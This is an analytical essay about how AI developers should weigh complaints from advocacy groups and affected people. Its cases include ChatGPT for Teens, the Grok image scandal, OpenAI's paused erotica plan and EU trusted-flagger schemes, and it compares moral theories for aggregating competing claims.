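An advocacy group that tests an assistant can turn a suspicion into something the developer can check. In August 2026, OpenAI began giving a version called ChatGPT for Teens to every user it detected as under 18. Constantin (2026) writes in *ChatGPT for Teens* that this version was supposed to avoid romantic language and not imply that it had feelings. Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that rates media for families, tested it and reported failures in five key areas (Bonifacic, 2026, *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*). Harrison Dupré (2026) adds in *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds* that some promised guardrails didn't work. OpenAI can answer a complaint like this much more easily than a general warning about chatbots and children, because the complaint compares the product with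 the company's own description of it. However, testers usually look for failures, so their results are weak evidence of how often an ordinary teenager would meet one.

Advocacy groups also collect cases. A helpline that hears from thousands of families can see a pattern that one family can't, and take it to a regulator. In August 2025, five months before the scandal over Grok's images, a coalition of consumer groups asked for an investigation of Grok's "spicy" mode, which made sexual pictures and videos. Other groups asked the White House budget office to stop federal agencies from buying Grok.

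If the developer won't listen, an advocacy group can approach companies the developer depends on. In November 2023, IBM, Apple, Disney and others stopped advertising on X after Media Matters, a left-leaning watchdog, published screenshots of their ads beside pro-Nazi posts. Elon Musk had also endorsed an antisemitic post that week, so the screenshots were probably not the only reason. Advertisers have less influence over the developer of an assistant funded mostly by subscriptions.

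Advocacy groups can also seek changes through lawmakers, but this is slower. Common Sense Media sponsored a California bill to restrict companion chatbots for children. The legislature passed it, but the governor vetoed it in October 2025.

Like advocacy groups, the press documents harm from AI assistants, though it doesn't usually claim to represent anyone. Reuters' reporters tested Grok on photos of themselves, and *The New York Times* counted the images Grok posted publicly. But editors look for striking stories, so an assistant's wrong deadline for a housing benefit will get less coverage than a sexualized picture, even if the wrong deadline harms more people.

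### The letters to Apple and Google

On January 14, 2026, 28 organizations asked Apple and Google to remove Grok and X from their app stores. In the letter to Apple, published as UltraViolet's *Coalition of 28 Digital Rights, Child Safety, and Women's Rights Organizations* (2026), the organizations argued that the apps violated Apple's own rules against apps used mainly for the "objectification of real people." Apple was a sensible target because it could act under its published rules without waiting for a court, and X would find it expensive to lose its place on iPhones.

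The groups relied on evidence from others. They cited a Bloomberg report on the researcher Genevieve Oh, who found that Grok's account posted about 6,700 sexually suggestive or "nudifying" images an hour, compared with 79 an hour for five leading undressing websites combined. They also cited Copyleaks, a content-analysis company, which found roughly one nonconsensual sexualized image a minute, or 60 an hour. Oh's figure for Grok is more than 100 times that of Copyleaks, probably because her category was much broader, but the groups' letter doesn't explain the difference. The letter also treats an apology as an admission, although Grok wrote the apology.

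The number of signatures adds little to this evidence. Some signers specialize in addressing sexual violence, but others, such as Friends of the Earth and #TeslaTakedown, a campaign against Musk's car company, don't. The Reuters report *Women's, advocacy groups call on Apple, Google to drop X and Grok* (Satter, 2026) describes the coalition as women's groups, tech watchdogs and progressive activists. A developer that reads Bloomberg's article, the letter and the news coverage of the letter might think it has several independent findings when they all come from the same count.

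X announced its limits on editing pictures of real people the same day. The letters may not have prompted this, since X would have had to read them, make a decision and change the product within hours. Several governments had already acted by then, and three US senators made the same demand of Apple and Google, according to Senator Wyden's office. The letters can't have led to X's earlier restriction of image generation to paying subscribers, because they criticize it.

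The letters' signatories also wanted both apps removed, which went further than the change X made. They deserve credit for publicly confronting Apple and Google with the companies' own rules, and for pointing out that a paywall would make money from the abuse without stopping it. Showing that the letters changed Grok would require evidence that Apple or Google pressed X because of them. The August filings are more impressive as warnings, though they didn't prevent the scandal.

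### Erotica for verified adults

In the Grok case, almost nobody outside Musk's companies defended the images. OpenAI's plan to allow erotica was harder to judge, because both sides had reasonable interests.

On October 14, 2025, Sam Altman announced that verified adults would be able to get erotica from ChatGPT starting in December. 404 Media's *ChatGPT's Hail Mary* reports his explanation that OpenAI had made ChatGPT restrictive out of concern for mental health, which made it less useful and enjoyable for many people who had no such problems. Altman wanted to "treat adult users like adults," and when people objected, he replied that OpenAI was not the "moral police of the world" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn't the 'moral police of the world'*).

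There is a good argument for adult freedom. Written erotica is legal in many countries, bookshops sell it, and a story about invented characters exposes no real person. A novelist or a lonely widower who wants such a story shouldn't have to accept a rule made for teenagers. People ChatGPT refuses can also go to Grok, which has fewer safeguards.

OpenAI had a commercial motive too. *Dating chatbot expert* (O'Brien, 2025) quotes an expert who expected erotic content to bring the company "quick money." This motive doesn't make the argument for freedom wrong, but it is a reason to be careful when a company speaks for customers who would pay it more. Few adults wanted to campaign publicly for erotica, so Altman became the most prominent representative of those who wanted it almost by default.

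The investor Mark Cuban objected to OpenAI's plan to allow erotica for adults in ChatGPT, predicting that parents and schools would abandon ChatGPT if they thought children could get past the age check (Roytburg, 2025, *Mark Cuban warns that OpenAI's new plan to allow adults-only erotica*). The National Center on Sexual Exploitation, which campaigns against pornography generally, asked OpenAI to pause the plan and warned of harm from artificial intimacy. Its objection therefore applied to adults as well, so a perfect age check would not have resolved it.

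OpenAI's own advisers also objected. On the day of Altman's announcement, the company had introduced a council of eight outside experts on well-being. According to press reports in March 2026, the council had unanimously opposed the plan that January over concerns that included emotional dependence and access by minors. OpenAI had chosen these experts, so it could hardly dismiss them as hostile campaigners, but it didn't have to follow their advice.

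The age check was a serious weakness. Axios' *AI distances itself from adult content that once drove the tech revolution* (2026) reports that OpenAI's system for predicting users' ages was wrong more than 10% of the time. If a service had 10 million teenage users and 90 million adults, and the system misjudged 10% of each group, it would treat 1 million teenagers as adults and 9 million adults as teenagers. The developer could make the system more cautious, but it would then wrongly restrict more adults. The developer could instead require identification from everyone who wants erotica, which would keep out more teenagers but might link people's legal names to their sexual conversations.

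In March 2026, OpenAI put the plan on indefinite hold. Axios attributes this to concerns among investors and internal teams, partly because of what had happened with Grok. TechSpot reports that OpenAI cited a need to focus on other products. According to Android Authority's *OpenAI is retreating from its NSFW chatbot plans* (2026), the company wanted to study the effects of explicit chats and emotional attachment before deciding. All three reasons may have mattered, so child-safety groups can't claim sole credit for the hold. In September, *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026), an article in the Brazilian newspaper Crítica, reported that the project still had no launch date and that ChatGPT still limited requests for erotica.

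OpenAI was right not to launch with such an unreliable age check. But the objection about minors is an argument against weak age checks, and the objection about attachment applies more to a chatbot that plays a lover than to one that writes a story on request. OpenAI could treat these as separate products and decide on each. It should also say what research result would settle the question, because otherwise a pause for research can become a permanent ban that nobody has to justify.

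### Which groups managers notice

In 1997, the management scholars Ronald Mitchell, Bradley Agle and Donna Wood proposed an explanation of why managers pay attention to some stakeholders and overlook others. They named three attributes:

- power, the ability to make the company do something it otherwise wouldn't
- legitimacy, a general perception that the group's demands are proper
- urgency, which depends on how critical the demand is and how badly a delay would hurt

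The more of these attributes managers think a group has, the more attention they give it. Because this depends on perception, managers can overlook a group with a good case, and a group can gain or lose an attribute within days. In a later survey of the chief executives of 80 large American companies, Agle, Mitchell and Jeffrey Sonnenfeld found that executives gave higher priority to groups they credited with these attributes. This supports the theory, but the survey relied on executives' own accounts of how they think.

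The theory fits the cases so far fairly well, although the ratings here are rough.

| Group | Power | Legitimacy | Urgency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women in Grok's images, at first | Low | High | High |
| OpenAI's investors, on erotica | High | High | High |
| Adults who wanted erotica | Some, as customers | Disputed | Low |
| People an assistant slanders without their knowledge | None | High | None that managers can see |

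Mitchell, Agle and Wood call a group with legitimacy and urgency but no power "dependent," because it needs someone else's power to get what it wants. The January letters were an attempt to gain that power by bringing in Apple and Google.

None of this shows whom managers should listen to. The theory would correctly predict that a developer answers an angry investor before a slandered plumber, but that doesn't justify the order. In this theory, "legitimacy" means only that people regard a demand as proper, and people have often regarded good demands as improper. A developer could use the theory to find complaints it has overlooked, by looking for those with a strong moral basis and no powerful supporters.

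### What platforms learned from giving some groups priority

Social media companies have long let selected organizations report harmful posts through a faster channel. *Publication of a study on trusted flaggers and Commission's draft guidelines* (Radel-Cormann, 2026) summarizes an EU study that found 47 such voluntary schemes, 31 of them run by platforms. Membership often depended on reputation.

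The Digital Services Act turned the practice into a legal status. National regulators can name an organization a "trusted flagger." Platforms must then prioritize its reports of illegal content, but they still decide whether to remove anything. The European Commission's *Trusted flaggers under the Digital Services Act (DSA)* lists three requirements: expertise in finding illegal content, independence from platforms, and careful, accurate and objective work. Only organizations based in the EU can apply.

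The EU's Digital Services Act doesn't require a trusted flagger to represent anyone. EDRi's *Trusted Flaggers guide for designation* (2023) lists a duty to represent collective interests, but that duty comes from an early draft of the law and isn't in the final version. Jahangir's *EU Border Agency Frontex Tests the Limits of Europe's Trusted Flagger Rules* (2026) reports that regulators had named 90 trusted flaggers in 22 countries by November 6, 2026. They include child-protection hotlines and anti-discrimination groups, but also copyright holders and private anti-piracy firms.

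These groups send only about 0.1% of the notices that very large platforms receive, according to Euroconsumers (2026), citing the Commission. At that level, giving their notices priority hardly delays anyone else's. If a team can review 1,000 reports a day, one priority report makes little difference, but 300 would take almost a third of the team's time away from ordinary people.

The faster channel seems to help. INACH's *digiQ's 2025 Annual Hate Speech Monitoring report* describes tests by digiQ, a Slovak trusted flagger. Platforms removed over 85% of the illegal content digiQ reported through channels for experts. Facebook took a median of 41 days to decide on reports made through its ordinary channel. TikTok took a median of half an hour to assess ordinary reports but left nearly 80% of the content up, so speed alone isn't a good measure.

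Results also vary by platform. e-Enfance's *Transparency Report 2025* (2026) covers a French group that runs a helpline for young people.

| Platform | Notices from e-Enfance | Removals | Removal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 1,021 | 845 | 83% |
| Instagram | 326 | 181 | 56% |
| Snapchat | 227 | 97 | 43% |
| X | 65 | 15 | 23% |
| YouTube | 52 | 18 | 35% |

These rates don't measure e-Enfance's accuracy. X may have wrongly kept illegal posts, TikTok may have removed some legal ones, or the posts on the two platforms may have been different. *Joint submission from Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) and ARTICLE 19* (2026) warns that platforms may check a trusted flagger's notices less thoroughly, in which case a high removal rate would partly reflect the group's status. To measure accuracy, independent reviewers would have to grade a random sample of notices, including those the platforms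 rejected.

An average removal rate can also hide a much lower rate for the hardest cases. Point de Contact (2026), another French group, sent 29,640 notices in 2025, and platforms removed 28,800 of the items, or 97%. The rate was 99.88% for child-protection content, according to Better Internet for Kids, but only 64% for intimate images shared without consent, according to INHOPE.

The official data are also too inconsistent to settle much. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (2026) compared the EU's public database with the platforms' own reports and found that the two sources' counts of actions prompted by trusted flaggers often differed by a factor of ten or more.

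The groups do this work mostly at their own expense. Sekwenz, Beadle and Parkin (2026), in *There is literally zero funding*, interviewed representatives of seven trusted flaggers. One organization had spent more than 200 hours on its application. Another could submit only 20 links at a time to Meta, and a third had to use a link that expired after an hour. Seven organizations are a small sample, and the researchers didn't interview any platforms. But if trusted flagger status costs money without bringing any in, it will favor groups that already have funding, such as those that copyright owners pay.

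Meta's voluntary Trusted Partner program had similar problems outside Europe. Internews, a non-profit that supports independent media and belonged to the program, reviewed it in 2023 with the help of two dozen partners. Many had waited months for an answer, even to urgent reports of threats. Partners in Ukraine often heard back within 72 hours, while reports about the war in Ethiopia could go unanswered for months. The review covered a small part of a program with more than 400 members, and Meta disputed that these partners' experience was typical. A priority channel is of little use without enough staff, and partners may stop looking for help elsewhere because they think they already have it.

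Trusted flagger systems deal with individual posts, which will be a further problem for a developer that wants to offer such a channel for its assistant. Offlimits had been a trusted flagger since September 2025 but still had to sue to stop Grok from producing new images. Reports about an assistant need to reach people who can change its training or filters, not only a team that deletes content.

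Officials want access to the faster channel too. In October 2026, the Commission proposed that Frontex, the EU's border agency, should seek trusted-flagger status and be able to ask national authorities for removal orders. In *European Commission Plan to Give Frontex Trusted Flagger Status Is A Threat*, Gullo (2026) reports that 28 rights groups want the Commission to withdraw the plan. They have a good case, because a platform may treat a notice as an order if it comes from an agency that can ask for one. Jahangir points out that the Commission's own draft guidelines advise against combining trusted-flagger status with the power to issue such orders.

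### What entitles a group to speak for others

A group's right to speak depends on what it is asking for. If it says that ChatGPT for Teens fails in a particular way, it needs evidence. OpenAI can repeat the group's test, so it makes little difference whether the group has members or a teenager asked for its help.

Expertise helps a group interpret evidence. A child psychologist may know better than a 15-year-old how a flattering chatbot affects teenagers, but the psychologist can't infer from that how much privacy the 15-year-old would give up for protection.

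Claims about what people want need support from those people. A group's members can provide it if they vote on the group's positions or can leave when they disagree. A mailing list of people who once signed a petition provides much less. A parents' organization can speak for its members as parents, but it knows less about what their children want.

Consent matters most when a group asks for something on behalf of one person. A woman whom Grok has undressed in a picture may want it deleted immediately or kept as evidence for a lawsuit. An organization that demands deletion without asking her could damage her case. European data-protection law allows people to authorize a non-profit to complain for them, as Holmen did with noyb.

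Heise's *Digital Services Act* notes that critics have called trusted flaggers an "opinion police." The broader criticism is that advocacy groups have influence without being elected. This has some merit, because a few donors can keep a group going even if the people it claims to help have never heard of it. A developer may also find it convenient to negotiate with three well-known organizations and say it has consulted the public.

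Many people can't complain for themselves. A seven-year-old can't write to a regulator, and a man can't object to a slander he has never seen. If nobody represented them, the developer would decide what they need, and it is no more elected than an advocacy group is. A group that only submits evidence and arguments doesn't take decisions away from anyone. It needs closer supervision if its complaints get priority, and letting it block a change requires a strong justification.

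This defense is weaker when the people concerned can speak and disagree with their representatives. In 2018, American anti-trafficking groups helped pass FOSTA, a law that made websites liable for promoting prostitution. Sex workers' organizations protested that it would close sites that sex workers used to screen clients and warn one another about dangerous ones. Lawmakers who listened only to groups speaking for victims would not have heard from people whose safety was also at stake. A developer could make the same mistake with erotica by listening to child-safety groups without asking the adults who would use it.

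### Checks on funding, methods and dissent

A group that wants priority for its complaints should disclose its main funders and any ties to the developer, its competitors or a government. In its *GNI Submission on the Draft Commission Guidelines on Trusted Flaggers*, the Global Network Initiative asks platforms to publish how many notices they accept and reject, with separate figures for flaggers linked to governments. A developer could publish the same figures for groups funded by its competitors. Ties should not automatically disqualify a group. Common Sense Media has worked with OpenAI since 2024 and still gave ChatGPT for Teens a very poor rating.

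Questions about funding can also be used to intimidate critics. In 2025, during its litigation with Musk, OpenAI subpoenaed The Midas Project, a small watchdog, for information about its funders. The Midas Project later signed the January letters against Musk's own assistant. EFF and ARTICLE 19 warn that groups acting as trusted flaggers may need protection from abusive campaigns. A reasonable compromise would be for groups to publish large donations and let an independent auditor check the rest, without naming small donors or victims.

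Groups should also publish their methods, including the prompts, the version of the assistant, the number of attempts and the number that failed. If some prompts are too dangerous to publish, the group can give them to the developer and an outside reviewer. Each year, the reviewer could also grade a random sample of the group's complaints without knowing who sent them. If 80 out of 100 are correct, the group's true accuracy is probably between 72% and 88%, a range narrow enough to distinguish a careful group from a careless one. A group that repeatedly sends unfounded complaints should have a chance to respond before it loses its priority, and the developer should still read its later complaints in the ordinary queue.

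Dissent is harder to check because a group has little reason to disclose it. The developer can ask the group whom it consulted, how many disagreed and why, and then contact some of the affected people independently. For a rule about teenagers, it could survey a few hundred of them with their parents' permission. If 40% oppose the group's request, the group may still be right about the danger, but it should argue from its evidence and stop claiming that teenagers want the rule.

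## How much moral weight each complaint deserves

A developer that has checked a complaint and asked the affected people what they want may still have to choose whom to disappoint. Suppose a developer could stop its assistant from repeating unproven accusations against private individuals. The restriction would lower the well-being of 2,000,000 users by 1 unit each, because they would have to look for the information elsewhere. It would also prevent 300 people from losing 2,000 units each when employers and neighbors believe false stories about them. Nobody can measure well-being this exactly, but invented numbers make it easier to see where moral theories disagree.

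### Leaving the choice to users

In the 1930s, the economist William Hutt popularized the term "consumer sovereignty" for the idea that buyers' choices should determine what companies produce. There is a good case for applying it to assistants, because users usually know their own needs better than a company does, and a developer that overrules them for their own good treats adults like children. Freedom of contract is the related idea that two parties who agree on terms shouldn't need a stranger's permission. If a subscriber wants a blunt assistant and a developer wants to sell one, people who dislike bluntness can buy a different one.

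What people will pay depends on how much money they have as well as how much they care. Losing a $200-a-month customer costs a company ten times as much revenue as losing a $20 one, even if the change harms the $20 customer more. Some paying users, such as those who relied on GPT-4o, have a claim because of what the developer promised them, but paying more doesn't make that claim stronger.

The 300 people in the example also never agreed to any contract. Most defenders of user choice try to protect them with John Stuart Mill's harm principle, under which people may do as they wish unless they harm others. *Value Alignment* (Gabriel and Keeling, 2024) cites the example of Sam Altman, who has argued for "broad bounds set by society" with user choice inside them. With that limit, the 2,000,000 users no longer win automatically, because false accusations harm people. Someone still has to decide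 what counts as harm and where the bounds lie.

### Why obedience and good intentions are not enough

Iason Gabriel and Geoff Keeling of Google describe alignment (giving AI systems suitable goals and values) as a relationship among the assistant, the user, the developer and society. In their account, an assistant is misaligned if it disproportionately favors one of these at another's expense. It could favor the user over society by helping with harassment, the developer over the user by encouraging dependence, or society over the user by restricting people's freedom too much in the name of national security.

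An assistant that did exactly what its user intended would avoid only some of these failures, because the user may intend to harm someone. Following the preferences revealed by users' clicks doesn't solve this either. Those preferences can be misinformed, harmful, or adaptive, which means that people have lowered their expectations to fit what they usually get. Someone who has always received poor answers in a minority language may have stopped complaining about them.

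A well-known alternative is that an assistant should be "helpful, honest and harmless," a formula from a 2021 paper by Amanda Askell and colleagues at Anthropic. Gabriel and Keeling accept that it has worked well for chatbots, but it gives little guidance when people's interests conflict. For example, an honest answer about a neighbor's illness may help the person who asked and harm the neighbor. Askell and colleagues aimed to serve the interests of everyone in the group. Gabriel and Keeling reply that such benefits and harms are hard to compare, and that sometimes it would be wrong to try. If the neighbor has a right to privacy, even a user's strong curiosity doesn't count against it.

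Gabriel and Keeling's deeper objection, in *A Matter of Principle?* (2025), is that neither approach takes seriously the need to justify an assistant's operation to the people it affects, who hold different beliefs about what is valuable. An assistant might be helpful, honest and harmless by the developer's own standards, and the developer might still be unable to answer someone who asks "Who gave you the right to decide?" Gabriel and Keeling therefore want assistants to follow principles that come from a fair process and treat everyone's claims fairly.

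A developer could treat the formula as a starting point and add rules for conflicts, but those rules would then settle the hard cases, and the developer would have to defend them. Gabriel and Keeling's word "disproportionately" is similarly incomplete. They would supplement it with principles that the public supports, but the people choosing those principles need some reason to prefer one to another.

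### Giving everyone affected a say

A simple version of the all-affected principle is that people should be able to influence collective decisions that affect them (Fung and Gray, 2024, *The All-Affected Principle*). *The All Affected Interests Principle* (Warren, 2017) explains that the principle is appealing because people without a say are likely to be subject to forces they can barely control. Someone whom an assistant slanders to strangers is in this position.

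Whom a decision affects depends on what is decided, which depends on who takes part. To escape this circle, the political theorist Robert Goodin argued in *Enfranchising all affected interests, and its alternatives* for including everyone whom any possible decision might affect, which could be nearly everyone in the world. *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle*, a critique, accepts this as the only coherent reading of the all-affected principle but points out that the principle then can't serve its original purpose of separating the people who should decide from everyone else.

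A developer that wanted a narrower version of the all-affected principle would have to choose one. Angell and Huseby (2020), in *The All Affected Principle*, ask whether every interest counts or only especially significant ones, and whether a person must be actually, probably or only possibly affected. Alternatively, the developer could include only people who are subject to the rules. This would cover users, who can lose their accounts, but leave out most third parties. Goodin later concluded, in *Enfranchising all subjected* (Goodin and Arrhenius, 2024), that this approach has serious difficulties and needs the all-affected principle to supplement it.

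Including the 300 doesn't protect them if everyone gets one vote, because the users outvote them 2,000,000 to 300. According to the critique of Goodin's view, if participation rests on interests, it isn't obvious that everyone should have an equal share. But even if votes were proportional to what each person stood to lose, the 300 would still lose, by 2,000,000 votes to 600,000. The all-affected principle is therefore more useful for choosing whom a developer should hear than for deciding what it should do.

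### Adding up gains and losses

A vote weighted by stakes gives the same result as utilitarianism if everyone votes for their own interest. Utilitarians choose whatever produces the most total well-being, counting each unit equally no matter who gets it. They would reject the restriction because it destroys 2,000,000 units to save 600,000. This method is fair in some ways. It includes people who never complain, and it gives a developer a reason to fix a fault that hurts 5,000 people before one that hurts 5 people just as badly.

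Adding up losses lets tiny ones outweigh grave ones if enough people share them. If each of an assistant's 800 million users lost a hundredth of a unit to a safeguard, perhaps through a second's delay, the total would be 8 million units. That total would justify dropping the safeguard even if almost 4,000 people then lost 2,000 units each. A developer with a large enough product could defend nearly any harm to a small group this way.

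Some philosophers think we should accept this. Alastair Norcross has argued that we already do, because we keep higher speed limits for convenience even though lower ones would save lives. Others give extra weight to people who are badly off. In the example, the restriction is the better choice if each unit the 300 lose counts more than 3.3 times as much as a unit the users lose. But any fixed weight only raises the number of users needed to outweigh the 300.

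A better reply is to limit what the developer may do to produce the larger total. Tomlin (2017) points out in *On Limited Aggregation* that someone can favor adding up claims when deciding whom to save and still believe that we may not kill one person to save many others. The developer's own product spreads the accusations, so the developer is harming the 300 rather than merely failing to help them, while most users would only lose a convenience. This gives the 300 a stronger claim than the numbers would give them, though a utilitarian who accepts this is no longer relying on the sum alone.

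### Comparing people one at a time

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon doesn't add up complaints. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), an act is wrong if it would be forbidden by principles that nobody could reasonably reject. People object on their own behalf and can't combine their objections. Scanlon imagines a worker at a television station who is trapped under equipment and receiving painful electric shocks during a World Cup match. Rescuers can free him only by interrupting the broadcast for fifteen minutes. Scanlon thinks they should free him however many people are watching, because no viewer has an objection nearly as strong as the worker's.

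By the same reasoning, the 300 get their restriction, and so would a single slandered person, even if it mildly annoyed 800 million users. The developer could explain the decision to any user by describing what someone else would go through without the restriction.

But it seems that the number of people affected should sometimes matter. Suppose the developer's engineers can fix only one of two faults this week. One will make a single person lose 2,000 units, and the other will make five people lose 2,000 units each. None of the five has a stronger objection than the single person, so comparing objections one to one gives no obvious reason to help the five.

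Scanlon's answer starts with one person on each side, whose claims are tied. If adding a second person to one side made no difference, that person's claim would not have "the same moral force" as the others. Extra people can therefore break a tie. Michael Otsuka has objected that this implicitly lets people combine their claims after all. Even if Scanlon's argument works, it applies only to ties. If each of the five would lose 1,990 units instead of 2,000, each of their claims would be slightly weaker than the single person's, and the single person would win.

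Few people would accept that result. Scanlon also suggested that a less serious harm can still be morally "relevant" to a more serious one, in which case the number of people who suffer each harm matters. Tomlin notes that this is difficult to fit into Scanlon's wider theory.

### Satisfying claims in proportion

The economist and philosopher John Broome treats fairness as only one part of what we ought to do. According to Piller's *Treating Broome Fairly*, Broome separates claims from other reasons for giving someone a good. A claim is a duty owed to that person. Improving an assistant's jokes may be a good idea, but the developer doesn't owe it to anyone. Some of the 2,000,000 users may therefore have lost something they had no claim to.

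Broome holds that fairness means satisfying claims in proportion to their strength. If a developer owes one person $30,000 and another $10,000 but has only $20,000, the first should get $15,000 and the second $5,000. A restriction can't be divided like this, because it either applies or doesn't. For such cases Broome proposes a weighted lottery, as Sharadin explains in *Fairness and the Strengths of Agents' Claims* (2016). If the users' losses do count as claims, the 300 should have a 2,000 in 2,001 chance (99.95%) of getting their restriction. The size of each group makes no difference, because each person's chance depends on the strength of their own claim.

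Under Broome's theory, two people with equal claims are treated perfectly fairly even if both get nothing. Piller stresses that Broome has a separate requirement to satisfy claims, and that other benefits can outweigh fairness. In *Kamm on fairness* (1998), Broome argues that tossing a coin is the fair way to choose between saving five people and saving one, but that we should save the five. His theory therefore leaves open whether the users' larger total should outweigh fairness to the 300. Its lottery also requires the exact strength of each claim, which nobody knows how to calculate.

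*The Fair Treatment of Unequal Claims*, an abstract for a talk that applies Broome's theory to AI, recommends some randomness in automated decisions, partly because of the scale at which AI systems operate. If many employers use one system to screen applicants, they could all reject the same person. A lottery would be reasonable for scarce places in a trial of a new feature. It would be a strange way to handle slander, since the man accused of fraud would be unlikely to accept losing a draw as a reason to dismiss his complaint. Often the developer can give each side part of what it wants by narrowing the restriction, for instance by letting the assistant report that charges exist without suggesting guilt.

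### Counting only claims that are serious enough

Alex Voorhoeve, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, tries to combine adding up claims with comparing them one to one, a view called limited aggregation. He set out his rule in *How should we aggregate competing claims?* (2014) and defended it further in *Why One Should Count only Claims with which One Can Sympathize* (2015). Under his rule, a person's claim is stronger the more they would gain from help and the worse off they would otherwise be. It counts only if it is strong enough compared with the strongest competing claim. The decision-maker then adds up the claims that count on each side and satisfies those with the larger total.

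For Voorhoeve, a claim counts if we could put it ahead of the strongest competing claim when we imagine it as our own and care about ourselves as much as morality allows. Someone about to become paraplegic may use her own resources to prevent that instead of saving a stranger's life, so enough cases of paraplegia can outweigh a death. No number of headaches can outweigh a death, because nobody may let a stranger die to avoid a headache.

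Voorhoeve cites a survey of 532 people in which 64% thought that enough cases of paraplegia could outweigh a death, but that no number of headaches could. Another 31% thought that no number of either could, and 4% thought that enough of either could. Most respondents were philosophy students or members of a philosophers' mailing list, so the survey is weak evidence of what the public thinks. Voorhoeve also mentions that in 1990, officials planning Oregon's Medicaid program, which pays for poor people's health care, recommended on grounds of cost-effectiveness that capping teeth take priority over treating life-threatening appendicitis. The public was outraged.

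In the restriction example, a user who would lose 1 unit couldn't decently put that loss ahead of a stranger's loss of 2,000. The users' claims therefore don't count, and the claims of the 300 prevail.

### When the smaller losses are serious

Now suppose the restriction wouldn't bother most users but would make 5,000 people lose 200 units each. They might be people who would otherwise have learned from the assistant about accusations against an investment adviser and kept their savings. Without the restriction, the 300 innocent people would still lose 2,000 units each.

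| Rule | 2,000,000 users lose 1 unit each | 5,000 people lose 200 units each |
|---|---|---|
| Head count | Users, by 2,000,000 to 300 | The 5,000, by 5,000 to 300 |
| Sum of losses | Users, by 2,000,000 to 600,000 | The 5,000, by 1,000,000 to 600,000 |
| Strongest individual claim | The 300 | The 300 |
| Broome's lottery, before other benefits | 99.95% chance for the 300 | 91% chance for the 300 |
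| Limited aggregation | The 300 | The 5,000, if a loss of 200 is serious enough to count against 2,000 |

Limited aggregation and the strongest-claim rule agreed in the first case but can disagree in this one. They disagree if someone may protect a large part of her savings instead of sparing a stranger a ruined reputation. Many people would say she may, since morality doesn't usually require us to give up that much for strangers. If so, limited aggregation counts the 5,000 claims, and together they outweigh the claim of the person whose reputation is at stake.

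That seems a more reasonable way to treat the 5,000 than ignoring their number. But it doesn't quite settle the case, because Voorhoeve limits his argument to harms that arise naturally, such as illness. Here a fraudster would take the savings, while the assistant would spread the false accusations. A developer has a stronger duty not to slander people than to protect investors from someone else's fraud, so the combined losses of the 5,000 might have to be considerably larger to outweigh the harm to the people falsely accused.

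### Problems with a cut-off

Suppose a claim counts only if it is at least a tenth as strong as the strongest competing claim. The 5,000 people who would each lose 200 units then outweigh the 300. If they would each lose 199 units instead, none of their claims count, and the 300 would prevail even against five million such people. It would be hard to explain why a loss half a percent smaller should change the outcome.

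Voorhoeve's test gives a reason for having a cut-off, but not a precise place to put it. A developer could avoid a sudden jump at the cut-off by gradually reducing the weight of claims to zero as they get smaller. Some claims would still be too small to matter in any number. If the weight never reached zero, enough tiny losses would again outweigh a grave one.

An option that nobody chooses can also change the result. Voorhoeve discusses a choice between saving a thousand people from paraplegia and saving a billion from losing a finger. If these are the only options, his rule could favor the billion. If it also becomes possible to save one person from death instead, the fingers no longer count and the rule favors preventing the paraplegia, even though the dying person still isn't saved. Voorhoeve replies that an option can matter without being chosen, and he compares this to a promise. You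 may keep your spare room empty, but if you promised it to a friend, you can't break that promise merely for privacy, though you might break it to house a refugee. This is a fair answer, because the promise rules out an empty room even if the refugee gets the room instead of the friend.

Tomlin found a more serious problem when each group contains claims of different strengths, as groups of complainants usually do. Suppose a restriction would harm 10,000 people by 30 units each and spare 1,000 people 200 units of harm each. With a cut-off of one-tenth, everyone's claim counts, and the claims against the restriction outweigh those for it by 300,000 to 200,000. The developer then learns that the restriction would also harm one more person by 2,000 units. This should strengthen the case against it. But if every claim must be at least a tenth as strong as the strongest one overall, the cut-off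 rises from 20 units to 200, and the 10,000 smaller claims no longer count. The claims for the restriction now outweigh those against it by 200,000 to 2,000. Tomlin compares this to an ethics adviser telling a lifeboat crew to turn around after they learn that the group they are about to save also includes a dying person.

Comparing each claim only with the strongest claim on the other side avoids this result, but then identical claims can count on one side and not on the other. In one of Tomlin's cases, a single person's mild impairment counts, while a billion people's equally mild impairments on the other side don't. Mann has since defended limited aggregation in *The relevance view*, and the dispute continues.

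Developers can often avoid the worst of this by not treating the choice as all or nothing. If one person would lose 2,000 units from a restriction, the developer may be able to exempt that person and weigh everyone else's claims. Limited aggregation is more useful as a warning against letting trivial annoyances add up to outweigh serious harm than as a formula for every case.

### Risk spread over many people

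A developer seldom knows in advance whom its assistant will slander. Suppose that any of 3,000,000 people could be among the 300 it slanders. Each has a 1-in-10,000 chance of losing 2,000 units, an average loss of 0.2 units. If the developer compares these average losses, a user who is certain to lose 1 unit has the stronger claim. The restriction then fails even under the strongest-claim rule, although 300 people will still lose 2,000 units each.

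One argument for comparing people this way is that if the 3,000,000 are all users who gain 1 unit from the unrestricted assistant, each of them could sensibly accept a risk worth 0.2. Norcross's example of speed limits is persuasive partly because most people who face the danger also benefit from fast roads. But someone who has never used the assistant gets nothing in exchange for the risk. The risk may also be much higher for some people, such as a court reporter whose name often appears next to descriptions of crimes.

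According to Tomlin, Otsuka would not add up many people's complaints about a low risk of death to outweigh one person's certain and serious harm. This view is appealing when the risk will probably never hurt anyone. But if 3,000,000 people face the risk and 300 of them are expected to be harmed, it could lead a developer to help one known victim and leave the 300 to be harmed. The developer should count those 300 predicted losses as grave, even though it doesn't yet know who will suffer them.

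Voorhoeve takes a similar approach to minor illnesses. A cold is usually trivial, but in a large population some colds will turn into life-threatening lung infections, and the people who get them have claims that count. Users' small losses may be similar. If 2,000,000 users lose 1 unit each on average, perhaps 1,000 of them lose 1,000 units each and the rest lose about half a unit. Under limited aggregation, those 1,000 people would outweigh the 300 by 1,000,000 to 600,000. A developer should check whether some users lose far more than the average before calling users' complaints trivial.

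### Complaints based on prejudice or false beliefs

Some complaints are sincere and strongly felt but give the developer no good reason to change anything. Suppose 1,000,000 users each lose 1 unit because the assistant gives same-sex couples the same wedding advice as anyone else. If it treated those couples worse, 800 people would each lose 1,000 units. Simply adding up the losses would favor the prejudiced users, by 1,000,000 units to 800,000.

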